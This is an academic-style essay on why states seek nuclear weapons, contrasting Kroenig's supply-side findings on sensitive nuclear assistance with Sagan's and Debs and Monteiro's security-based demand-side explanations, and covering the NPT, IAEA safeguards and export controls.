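# Why States Seek Nuclear Weapons: Supply-Side and Demand-Side Explanations

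## What a nuclear weapons programme needs and how it is controlled

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them before. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts their combined inventory at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. More than 180 other states have none, although many could afford a bomb and some already have plants that can make the material for one. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about why so few states have built the weapon. Some say that most states lack the means, while others say that most do not want it, and the two explanations imply quite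 different government policies.

### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A programme also needs a workable design, engineers who can build and test the parts, and eventually an aircraft or missile to deliver the weapon. None of these can produce a bomb without fissile material, so governments that want to stop the spread of weapons have concentrated on the two industrial routes to it, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

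The uranium route to a weapon depends on enrichment. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction; only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises that share, nowadays nearly always by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to 5 per cent removes most of the uranium-238 that has to be removed to reach 90 per cent. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. An ideal plant that wastes nothing has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 per cent, and only about 130 more to reach 90 per cent. International rules treat uranium below 20 per cent as unsuitable for direct use in weapons. That threshold is partly a convention. Friederike Frieß and colleagues,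 in the appendix on fissile material in Kristensen and Korda's chapter, cite studies showing that uranium above 10 per cent could make a practical weapon.

Reprocessing supplies plutonium for weapons. Some of the uranium-238 in a running reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically from the spent fuel. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90 per cent of the isotope plutonium-239, but plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel contains only 50 to 60 per cent. Frieß and colleagues nonetheless judge the lower grade usable even in a first-generation weapon.

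Civilian and military programmes therefore share most of their technology, and any state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapon material. Commercial plants are often far larger than military ones. Pakistan's military enrichment plant at Kahuta has a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort). The plant at Gronau in Germany, which makes reactor fuel, has a capacity of 3.6 million, at least 80 times as much. Civilian plutonium stocks can also be much larger than military ones. North Korea has an arsenal and about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium, as well as an unknown amount of highly enriched uranium. Japan has no nuclear weapons but owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in France and Britain and all of it under safeguards or monitoring. Scholars call a position like Japan's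 nuclear latency, meaning the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having done so.

### From exploration to acquisition

Researchers divide the path to a bomb into stages, and the standard four are explore, pursue, acquire and possess (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). A state explores when its government has someone study the option seriously, and pursues when it runs a programme meant to produce a weapon. It acquires when it produces one, and possesses for as long as it keeps its weapons.

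Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the record country by country and found that some 31 states at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 launched a programme and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. The 10 are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which built a few devices and later dismantled them. About a third of the states that explored nuclear weapons therefore acquired them, as did more than half of those that launched a programme.

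These counts are less certain than they look, partly because states keep programmes secret and partly because researchers define a programme differently. Harvard's Belfer Center, which co-published Bleek's paper, gives 17 programmes in its summary, while the other publisher's summary gives 16. Jo and Gartzke, in the codebook for a dataset that many later studies use, list neither Australia nor Egypt as having had a programme. Australia took part in Britain's weapons work in the 1950s, which they treat as a British project, and Egypt's ambitions of the late 1950s and 1960s never became a programme. Another researcher could reasonably code either case differently. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warns in a review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), that nobody can be sure the data are accurate or complete. The data are also biased. Ogilvie-White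 (1996), in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, observed that scholars know most about governments that have been open about their weapons, and tend to apply what they learn from them to states that hide theirs.

### The institutions

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, is a bargain between two classes of state. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In Article I they undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise in Article II not to receive or make such weapons or seek help in making them, and in Article III they accept inspection. In exchange they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, which is largely the same technology a weapons programme needs, and a promise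 from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a document, though the treaty remains in force. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran.

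The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that the non-nuclear states keep their commitments. Under its safeguards, each state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify that none has gone missing. For highly enriched uranium, the amount of concern, called a "significant quantity", is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At the end of June 2025 the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (IAEA 2025). Checking declared material does little to uncover a secret plant, so the agency also asks states to adopt an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access; 144 states had one. According to an EU statement on the results for 2025, the agency had reached its "broader conclusion", meaning that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. States with very little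 material can have a lighter arrangement. In its report on 2024, the IAEA drew no conclusions about the 15 states that still had the original version of this arrangement. Inspectors can report a problem, but they have no power to seize material or close a plant.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting states that agree on what to sell and to whom. They formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members keep common lists of nuclear and dual-use goods and have agreed to be especially restrained in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Each government applies the group's guidelines through its own export licences. The guidelines are not a treaty, and sellers outside the group can ignore them. Members also make exceptions for political reasons, as they did in 2008 for India, which is still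 outside the NPT and, as Frieß and colleagues record, opens none of its reprocessing plants to IAEA inspectors. Together with safeguards, such export rules make up a denial regime, meaning the rules and practices by which the holders of a technology keep others from getting it.

A security guarantee, often called a nuclear umbrella, is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It addresses the ally's fears rather than its technical ability to build a bomb. The United States extends such a guarantee to its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), to Japan and to South Korea. An ally that trusts the promise has less reason to build its own bomb, and Gartzke and Kroenig report research supporting this in their introduction to a journal issue on proliferation. But the effect depends on that trust, and SIPRI (2026) judges that American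 commitments of this kind are losing credibility.

A security guarantee is also a stronger commitment than an assurance. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for American aid and "security assurances", which did not oblige any state to fight for it. Ogilvie-White noted in 1996 that Ukraine had completed the transfer without suffering threats to its security, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

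### Opportunity and willingness

Scholars of war distinguish between opportunity, whether a state can do something, and willingness, whether it wants to. The supply side of proliferation is opportunity, which includes the materials, technology, industry, expertise and foreign help that make a state able to build the weapon. The demand side is willingness, which includes the threats, hopes of prestige, leaders' beliefs and domestic interests that make a state want it. Japan has ample means but has not built a bomb, while Egypt in the 1960s wanted one but never got as far as a programme. Scholars agree that a bomb requires both opportunity and willingness, but they disagree about which of the two differs enough between states to explain who has the weapon, and which outsiders can do more to change.

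If most states lack nuclear weapons because they cannot build them, the remedy is to restrict access through export licences, inspections, pressure on suppliers and perhaps sabotage. If most states simply do not want them, these controls make only a marginal difference, and the long-term task is to keep demand low through reassurance, bargains and attention to domestic politics in countries that might change their minds.

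However, one can favour supply controls while thinking that demand is everything. Jacques Hymans, surveying the field in 2006, traced the American preference for strict supply controls to realists, who see states as competing for security in a world without a higher authority. Realists think nuclear weapons are so valuable that almost any state would want them, which leaves supply as the only thing to restrict. Hymans rejects this premise because the rampant proliferation it implies never happened. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from a similar premise but reach the opposite conclusion. In their review of the literature, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation*, they argue that the weapon confers so much security and power that demand will persist when supply shrinks, so scarcity mainly raises the price. Whether a higher price deters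 a government presumably still depends on the strength of its demand for the weapon.

Sagan (2010) objects to dividing causes into supply and demand because, he argues, scholars who do so have neglected how each affects the other. A country that builds an enrichment plant for fuel also acquires engineers and officials with ideas about what else it could do, and a government that has decided to build a bomb seeks the technology to do so. Because influence runs both ways, it is hard to infer from a correlation between supply and demand which one caused the other.

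### How the debate developed

Much early writing on the subject assumed technical momentum, which Ogilvie-White describes as the view that states would build nuclear weapons as soon as they could. This view lay behind the gloomy forecasts of the early 1960s. Realism was also influential in those decades, and had the practical advantage of letting scholars explain a state's decisions by its rivals and alliances, without access to its government's secret deliberations.

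The end of the Cold War, which the review chapter *International security* (2017) treats as the turning point, made realism less dominant. In the mid-1990s, Sagan complained in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* that scholars had barely examined the question and had assumed the reasons were military. Over the next decade or so, others looked for different motives. Hymans studied the psychology of leaders, Etel Solingen the preferences of ruling elites, and Maria Rublee the influence of international norms.

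Around 2009, researchers returned to supply-side explanations, this time with large datasets. Matthew Kroenig argued that the important factor is sensitive nuclear assistance, his term for state help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), extended the argument to civilian nuclear cooperation, meaning help with reactors, fuel, training and research for declared peaceful use. From a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, he concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, disputed the broader worry about nuclear energy. It concluded that states with nuclear energy programmes had not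 been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and that such programmes raised political obstacles to doing so. By then some researchers, including Debs and Monteiro, had turned to models in which a state that wants the bomb, its enemies and its allies react to one another.

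## The view that states build the bomb when they are able to

The supply-side case starts from the realists' premise that almost any state would want the bomb. If demand differs little between states, whether a state gets the bomb will depend mostly on its ability to make one. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the fullest statement of this view, says this is probably why measures of demand explain so little in his data.

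Industry and foreign help let a state build a weapon with less money, time and trouble with other states, so a government that only moderately wants the bomb may go ahead. Ability can also create temptation this way, since a capable state has to keep deciding against a weapon it would never seriously consider if it were less capable.

The technical momentum argument is a much stronger version of this view. According to Ogilvie-White, it was behind President Kennedy's warning in the early 1960s that the United States might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* records that Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, took a similar view in the 1970s, calling nuclear energy programmes the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the weapon. But many states that could have built the weapon never did. In *The Dynamics of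 Nuclear Proliferation*, Meyer built the first statistical model of why particular countries went nuclear when they did, and found that political and military factors accounted for their decisions.

A weaker version of the momentum argument, in which the technology makes a bomb more likely but not inevitable, is easier to defend. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argues that civilian cooperation leaves behind a bureaucracy and scientific knowledge that make a state more willing to start a weapons programme.

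### How foreign help shortens the path

Kroenig's contribution is to count foreign help, as well as domestic industry, as a source of ability. He gives four reasons why foreign help should matter, and the first is that a supplier can hand over a design that already works. Nobody publishes complete designs for enrichment plants or for implosion weapons, which use explosives to squeeze the fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Kroenig writes that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its implosion weapon without Chinese blueprints.

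Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, which is skill that engineers gain through practice and cannot write down. A centrifuge spins at around 300 metres a second, close to the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often crash it. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before it settled on electromagnetic separation. A supplier can spare the recipient some of this trial and error by sending people. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational.

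Foreign help also saves money. Iraq spent many billions of dollars and never got a weapon, whereas suppliers with a strategic interest in the recipient have often charged little or nothing. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China the key components of its Lanzhou enrichment plant and its Jiuquan reprocessing plants.

Finally, foreign help reduces the time during which outsiders can interfere. An unfinished programme exposes a state to sanctions, diplomatic pressure and sometimes military attack, such as Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. A state that imports a plant may have the capability before its opponents have agreed on what to do.

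Israel is Kroenig's best case. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. Between 1959 and 1965 France built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon. Kroenig thinks Washington understood the project too late to stop it, but the record suggests that Washington also held back. Leon Sigal, reviewing Kroenig's later book in Pacific Affairs, points out that American intelligence had detected the programme by early 1958. President Kennedy threatened Israel with the loss of American support, but then settled for occasional one-day visits to Dimona under tight Israeli control. French help clearly saved Israel years of work, but it is uncertain whether the time saved protected Israel from American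 pressure.

In the other two cases, the country that received nuclear help later gave it to others. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants. China tested a weapon in 1964, four years after the help ended. From 1981 to 1986 China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. George Michael, in a review of *Exporting the Bomb* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the uranium at 50 kilograms, enough for two basic devices by the IAEA's rule of thumb. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990. It then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. North Korea tested a device in 2006, though Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that it used plutonium and so owed little to Khan's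 centrifuges.

Kroenig contrasts these countries with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union for sensitive help in the 1960s and then asked China. Both refused, and Egypt never got beyond a rudimentary civilian programme. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the refusals may have stopped a determined government, or Egypt's interest may have been too slight to survive them. Kroenig's dataset also counts Egypt as a recipient from 1980, when France helped it with reprocessing. He evidently considers that help too small to matter, but his statistical model cannot account for its size.

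### The statistical study

Kroenig's main evidence is a dataset of all states from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per state per year. A state acquires nuclear weapons in the year it first explodes a device or, if it does not test promptly, the year it first assembles a deliverable weapon. A state counts as a recipient from the first year a capable supplier state gives it sensitive nuclear assistance. Reactors, uranium mining, fuel services, scientific exchanges, bombers and missiles do not count as sensitive assistance. Kroenig required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients.

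| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment |
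| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |

Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. A quarter of the twelve recipients therefore acquired the bomb, compared with about 4 per cent of the other 140-odd countries. Sensitive assistance is neither necessary nor sufficient, since six states built the bomb without it and eight of the twelve recipients have no bomb today.

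To control for other differences between states, Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that a state acquires the weapon at a given moment if it has not already done so, and the model takes the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline that can vary freely over time, each x is a characteristic of the state, and each β is estimated from the data. Raising a characteristic by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β), which is the hazard ratio. For sensitive assistance β is 2.093, so the hazard is 8.1 times as high for a recipient as for an otherwise similar state, an increase of 711 per cent.

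Kroenig ran the model on 156 countries and then on only the 18 that had weapons programmes. The table shows his main coefficients as hazard ratios.

| Characteristic | All states | States with programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Industrial capacity | 30.9 | 26.5 |
| Enduring rivalry | 10.8 (weak) | 4.6 (not significant) |
| Nuclear-armed ally | 0.17 (weak) | 0.44 (not significant) |

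"Weak" here means significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among states already running programmes, sensitive assistance raises the hazard by 338 per cent. The industrial threshold has by far the largest effect, raising the hazard by 2,986 per cent. A state crosses it when it produces its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Kroenig also found that an extra point on a twenty-point democracy scale raised the hazard by 12 per cent, and that openness to trade made no detectable difference.

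These are relative increases in a very small risk. The full sample has at most nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, or roughly one per 650 country-years. Eight times that rate is still only a little over 1 per cent a year.

Kroenig concludes that the data strongly support the supply side and only modestly support demand, but his coefficients do not differ that sharply. In the full sample the estimate for rivalry is larger than the one for assistance, and among states with programmes the two are about equal. Rivalry does worse because its estimates are less precise, which could easily happen with so few acquisitions even if rivals were a strong cause. Limiting the sample to states with programmes also puts demand at a disadvantage, because these governments have already decided that they want the weapon, and rivals and allies had much of their influence before that point. Kroenig does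 report in a note that he got similar results when he looked at which states explored or pursued the weapon.

Another problem is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In the raw data, about 75 per cent of recipients' country-years were above the industrial threshold, against 23 per cent for other states, and 76 per cent had an enduring rivalry, against 27 per cent. Kroenig therefore matched each observation of a recipient with the most similar observation of a state without assistance, which narrowed the gaps to 75 against 73 per cent for industry and 77 against 74 per cent for rivalry. In the matched sample of 280 observations from 48 countries, he puts the effect of assistance at more than 1,200 per cent. (The coefficient he prints implies a hazard 12.8 times as high, an increase of about 1,180 per cent.) Matching can balance only measured characteristics, and it leaves open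 whether states that already meant to build the bomb sought help.

Kroenig acknowledges that the small number of cases limits these findings. His result holds if he drops any one of China, Israel or Pakistan, but sensitive assistance is no longer statistically significant if he drops any two. He does not find this surprising, since only one assisted acquisition then remains. That is fair, but it also means that the finding depends on three cases. His standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 for the main hazard ratio. Foreign help very probably makes acquisition more likely, but the figure of 711 per cent is only a rough guide to how much.

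### Why suppliers supply

A state that shares its nuclear technology may later face a weapon it helped to build. Kroenig's companion article, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), examines why governments take this risk and finds little evidence in the data that they do it for money. He argues that they do it because proliferation hurts powerful states more than weak ones.

Kroenig defines a powerful state as one that could put troops on the recipient's territory. In a 2010 talk, also published as *Exporting the Bomb*, he lists the disadvantages for such a state when the recipient gets the bomb. It can no longer invade safely, and its threats to do so become less credible. It may be drawn into a regional nuclear crisis. It has to devote diplomatic, military and intelligence effort to the new arsenal, and allies that acquire their own weapons need its protection less. A state that could never have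 invaded faces none of these disadvantages, and may gain if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival.

A state should therefore be less likely to help a country it could invade, more likely to help one with which it shares an enemy, and less likely to help anyone if it depends on a superpower that objects. Kroenig found support for all three predictions in data on transfers from 1951 to 2000. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that he also found members of the NPT less likely to provide help.

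France and Israel fit this argument well. The Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how little military power France could still project. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, supported the rebellion France was fighting in Algeria and led the Arab coalition against Israel. The United States had more to lose, because a clash in the region could escalate into one between the superpowers, as an American intelligence estimate warned in 1963, according to the Wilson Center's account of a *Book Discussion* with Kroenig. Argentina's dealings with Libya illustrate the effect of dependence on a superpower. In 1985 Argentina considered supplying Libya with reprocessing facilities but dropped the plan under American pressure.

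Soviet help to China fits Kroenig's theory less well. The Soviet Union could send an army into China, so by the theory it should have refused, but the two countries also shared an enemy in the United States. Kroenig says that the shared enemy mattered more for a time and that Moscow helped grudgingly. Sigal thinks Kroenig is explaining the case away. The theory gives no way to tell in advance which consideration will prevail when two of them conflict, so it can accommodate both the help and its withdrawal in 1960.

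Michael objects that Kroenig underrates money, and cites North Korea's dealings with Syria and Russia's with Iran. Some of this disagreement is over definitions, because North Korea is thought to have built a reactor in Syria, and Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive. Profit may well explain much of the trade in less dangerous technology. But even Sagan, best known for his work on demand, agreed in an endorsement of Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* that governments rarely make the transfers Kroenig does count simply for economic benefit.

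But Kroenig's second argument makes his first harder to prove. If suppliers prefer states that share their enemies, the recipients will tend to be states with dangerous enemies, and such states have the strongest reasons to want a bomb anyway.

### What follows for policy

On this view, governments should guard enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs, but can be more relaxed about reactors. Kroenig found that help with reactors was, if anything, associated with a lower chance of acquiring the bomb. He suggests that the NPT's exchange of civilian technology for restraint may be working.

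If suppliers act for strategic reasons, offering them money will do little to stop them. A superpower has more influence over states that rely on it for protection, so a nuclear umbrella can reduce the supply of sensitive technology as well as the demand for weapons. The end of an alliance has the opposite effect. Kroenig warned in 2009 that North Korea, having lost its Soviet patron, could sell nuclear technology without offending a protector. He expected China to become more careful as its military reach grew. A year later he argued that Russia and China were reluctant to help stop Iran's nuclear programme because an Iranian bomb threatened them less than it threatened the United States. He thought Washington had to be ready either to live with such a bomb or to stop the programme itself.

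All this depends on powerful states using their influence, but Sigal shows that the United States has often had other priorities. For example, it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan more than it wanted to keep Pakistan from building a bomb.

Export controls also don't address industrial capacity, the factor with the largest estimated effect in Kroenig's study. Suppliers can withhold a reprocessing plant, but nobody proposes to keep poor countries from making steel or generating electricity. If industrial capacity matters as much as he finds, economic growth will keep increasing the number of states that could build the weapon, however well suppliers guard their technology.

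## The view that states build the bomb when they are threatened and unprotected

Technical ability alone cannot explain why states build nuclear weapons. In the mid-1990s Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build a bomb in a crash programme, three times as many as have ever built one. Demand-side realists explain the gap by differences in how threatened states are. No world government protects states from one another, so a state whose enemy has nuclear weapons or a much stronger army must find its own way to deter an attack. A strong state can build a bomb, but a weak one may have to rely on a nuclear-armed ally and worry whether that ally would risk nuclear retaliation on its behalf. In this view, demand for the weapon rises and falls with the threats a state faces and the protection it has, whereas the supply-side argument treats demand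 as roughly constant.

### Sagan's security model

Sagan calls this explanation the "security model" and compares it with two others, based on domestic politics and on norms. In this model, every new arsenal threatens another state, which then needs its own. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said in 1984 that "proliferation begets proliferation."

On this view, nuclear weapons spread because one state's bomb, or the prospect of one, drives its rivals to seek their own. During the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan worked on the bomb because each feared that the others might get it first. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told his atomic officials that "the balance has been destroyed" and demanded a Soviet weapon as soon as possible. Britain and France built theirs to counter the Soviet Union because they doubted that the United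 States would defend them once Soviet forces could strike back at American territory. China had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s and could not rely on its Soviet ally. India fought China in 1962, saw it test a bomb in 1964, and exploded its own device in 1974, after which Pakistan had to follow.

In this model, states show restraint because they face no threat or because a threat has disappeared. South Africa built six weapons while Cuban troops and Soviet arms were pouring into Angola, and destroyed them when the Cold War ended. Argentina and Brazil, which had not fought each other since 1828, renounced their programmes in 1990. Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons partly because many Ukrainians could not imagine Russia as a military enemy.

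If this view is right, American security guarantees matter more than anything else in nonproliferation policy. The NPT is useful because it lets neighbours stay non-nuclear together, each with some warning if another cheats. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm hardly matters, since keeping it would not make anyone else safer. The model also implies that policy can only delay the spread of nuclear weapons, because each new nuclear state gives its neighbours a reason to build their own.

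Sagan accepts that the model explains some cases well, but he distrusts the evidence for it. Much of it is leaders' own accounts of their decisions, and a leader who has spent a fortune on a bomb will say that national security required it, whether or not it did. The rest is mostly coincidence in timing. Scholars start with a decision to build or abstain, then look for the threat that "must" have emerged or faded to cause it. Most governments can point to some danger at most times, so the search rarely fails. Ukraine shows how unreliable this method is, since the Russian threat that supposedly did not exist in the 1990s turned out to be real.

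India is Sagan's main counterexample. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon by 1967 or 1968. A government that urgently needed a deterrent against China would have started a crash programme after the Chinese test or pressed a nuclear power for protection. India started no crash programme and never consistently sought a guarantee. Its test came ten years after China's and less than three years after it defeated Pakistan, when it was arguably safer than before.

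### Why a threatened state may still fail

The simple security model also predicts more nuclear-armed states than exist. Iraq, Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany all faced dangerous enemies, and none of them has the weapon. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) keeps security as the main cause but adds the reactions of the state's enemies and allies, and *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) develops the argument at book length. Debs and Monteiro too hold that a state needs both willingness and opportunity, but by opportunity they mean mainly the chance to build a bomb without being attacked first, rather than access to technology.

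A nuclear programme has a cost, C, for a state and brings it a security benefit, B. The benefit is large when the threat is serious. It is smaller when the state can already defend itself with conventional forces, or when an ally reliably protects everything the state cares about. The state is willing to build the bomb when B is greater than C.

Its adversary then has to decide whether to attack before the weapon is ready. A preventive war would cost the adversary W, and living with a new nuclear power would cost it L. If W is smaller than L, the danger of attack is credible even if nobody has made a threat aloud. In simplified form, then, a state acquires the bomb only when

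B > C and W > L

A state with weak conventional forces gains more from a bomb, but it is also easier to attack, and its adversary has more to lose by waiting. Weak states without an ally's protection may therefore want the weapon badly and still fail to get it, either because they are attacked or because they expect to be and give up. In principle such a state could finish a bomb in secret, but Debs and Monteiro say this has never happened and is unlikely now that surveillance and inspections are so much better.

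An ally reduces a state's need for a bomb by protecting it, but also makes a preventive attack on the state riskier, because the attacker may have to fight the ally as well. A state with an ally that is only half reliable can therefore still be frightened enough to want the bomb while being safe enough from attack to finish building it. The table gives the predictions for states that face a serious threat.

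| | Reliable ally | Unreliable ally | No nuclear-armed ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong against its adversary** | Does not want the bomb | Builds it unless the ally offers more protection | Builds it (Soviet Union) |
| **Weak against its adversary** | Does not want the bomb | Builds it unless the ally threatens to leave (Pakistan built it, Taiwan stopped) | Wants it but cannot finish (Iraq) |

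States that face no serious threat do not build the bomb at all.

An ally may be able to stop a weak state from building the bomb by threatening to abandon it, because the state would be open to attack without its protector. A strong state could finish the bomb alone, so the ally has to offer it more protection instead, through firmer pledges, troops or nuclear weapons on its territory.

### How Monteiro and Debs coded their cases

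The appendix to the 2014 article covers 31 episodes of nuclear development in 27 countries. It counts as an adversary any country that the government saw as a direct threat serious enough to justify the bomb and that could go to war on its own initiative. Monteiro and Debs identified the adversaries from the historical literature on each case.

To identify a state's allies, they look for the last international crisis before its nuclear programme ended in which it and an adversary were on opposite sides. A nuclear power that took part on the state's side counts as its ally. If none did, they ask whether a superpower was involved and which side welcomed its involvement, then whether the superpower had a defence treaty with either side, and finally whether it had prepared to help. Under this last test, the United States counts as an informal ally of neutral Sweden.

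Relative power is measured as the state's score on a standard index of national capability divided by that of its adversaries over the last three years of the programme. The index combines population, industry and military strength.

Only two states in the appendix, the United States and the Soviet Union, acquired the bomb without a nuclear-armed ally. The United States had about twice the combined power of Germany and Japan, and the Soviet Union had 55 per cent of the power of the United States. Seven other countries had an adversary but no nuclear-armed ally: Algeria, Iran after 1984, Iraq, Libya, Switzerland, Syria and Yugoslavia. None of them acquired the bomb, and all but Algeria had less than a tenth of their adversaries' power.

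This pattern supports the theory, but the measurements are rough. Egypt scores more than four times as high as Israel for 1955 to 1967 and also had Soviet backing. On those figures Egypt should have had every opportunity to build a weapon, but Israel built one instead and won the 1967 war in six days. North Korea scores 45 per cent of the combined power of South Korea and the United States, which is probably a mistake, since Iran scores only 9 per cent against Israel and the United States. The theory also has no fixed threshold for how strong a state must be to deter an attack. Debs and Monteiro credit North Korea's success largely to its ability to damage South Korea with conventional weapons, which the index does not measure.

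Sagan's objection also applies in part to their coding of adversaries. The coding depends on whom a government feared, and much of what historians know about that comes from the officials who made the decision.

### Pakistan after 1971

In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned East Pakistan into independent Bangladesh. Monteiro and Debs date Pakistan's nuclear development from 1972, two years before India's test. Contrary to the simplest version of the chain reaction, the Indian bomb therefore cannot have started the programme, although it gave Pakistan a further reason to continue. Sagan suggests that Pakistan may be one of the better examples of a state that sought the bomb to defend itself against a conventional threat.

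Pakistan's motive fits the theory well. It had just lost half its territory, and its power was 18 per cent of India's. In 1974 its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if Pakistan were satisfied with its conventional arms it would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. The statement, which Debs and Monteiro put at the front of their book, suggests that he saw the bomb as a substitute for an army that could hold off India. But a prime minister who wanted other governments to sell him weapons would say the same thing, so the statement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

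It is harder to explain how a state as weak as Pakistan managed to finish a weapon. India was much stronger and had the Soviet Union as an informal ally, so it should have been able to threaten a preventive attack. Debs and Monteiro attribute Pakistan's success to its relationship with the United States, with which it had a formal defence agreement. In the 1980s, moderate American protection made an Indian strike riskier, but Pakistan still wanted its own weapon because it doubted that the protection would last. It finished the weapon with Chinese help and tested one in 1998.

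This explanation is plausible but incomplete. India might have held back even without an American commitment to Pakistan, since a strike could have started another war. And by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the United States should have been able to stop such a weak ally by threatening to abandon it, as it did with Taiwan. The theory does not explain why Washington, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, made little use of this leverage.

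### Do security guarantees reduce the demand for weapons?

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested whether guarantees work as the theory expects, using a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduced recipients' inclination to proliferate. In a 2014 draft, Neil Narang found that the more precise and institutionalised a state's alliance with a nuclear power was, the less the state spent on defence and the less likely it was to pursue a nuclear weapon.

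Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) found strong statistical evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that an alliance does, and no evidence that stationing troops does. Reiter argues that security commitments work by easing the fear of abandonment in a war. They can also create a fear of entrapment, or being dragged by the ally into an unwanted war, so some threatened states refuse to host nuclear weapons.

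Debs and Monteiro question the result on troops, because worries about American troop withdrawals were a crucial reason for South Korea's and Taiwan's interest in the bomb in the 1970s. Both findings could be true, since losing troops may alarm an ally even if countries that host troops are, on average, no less likely to want the bomb than other countries.

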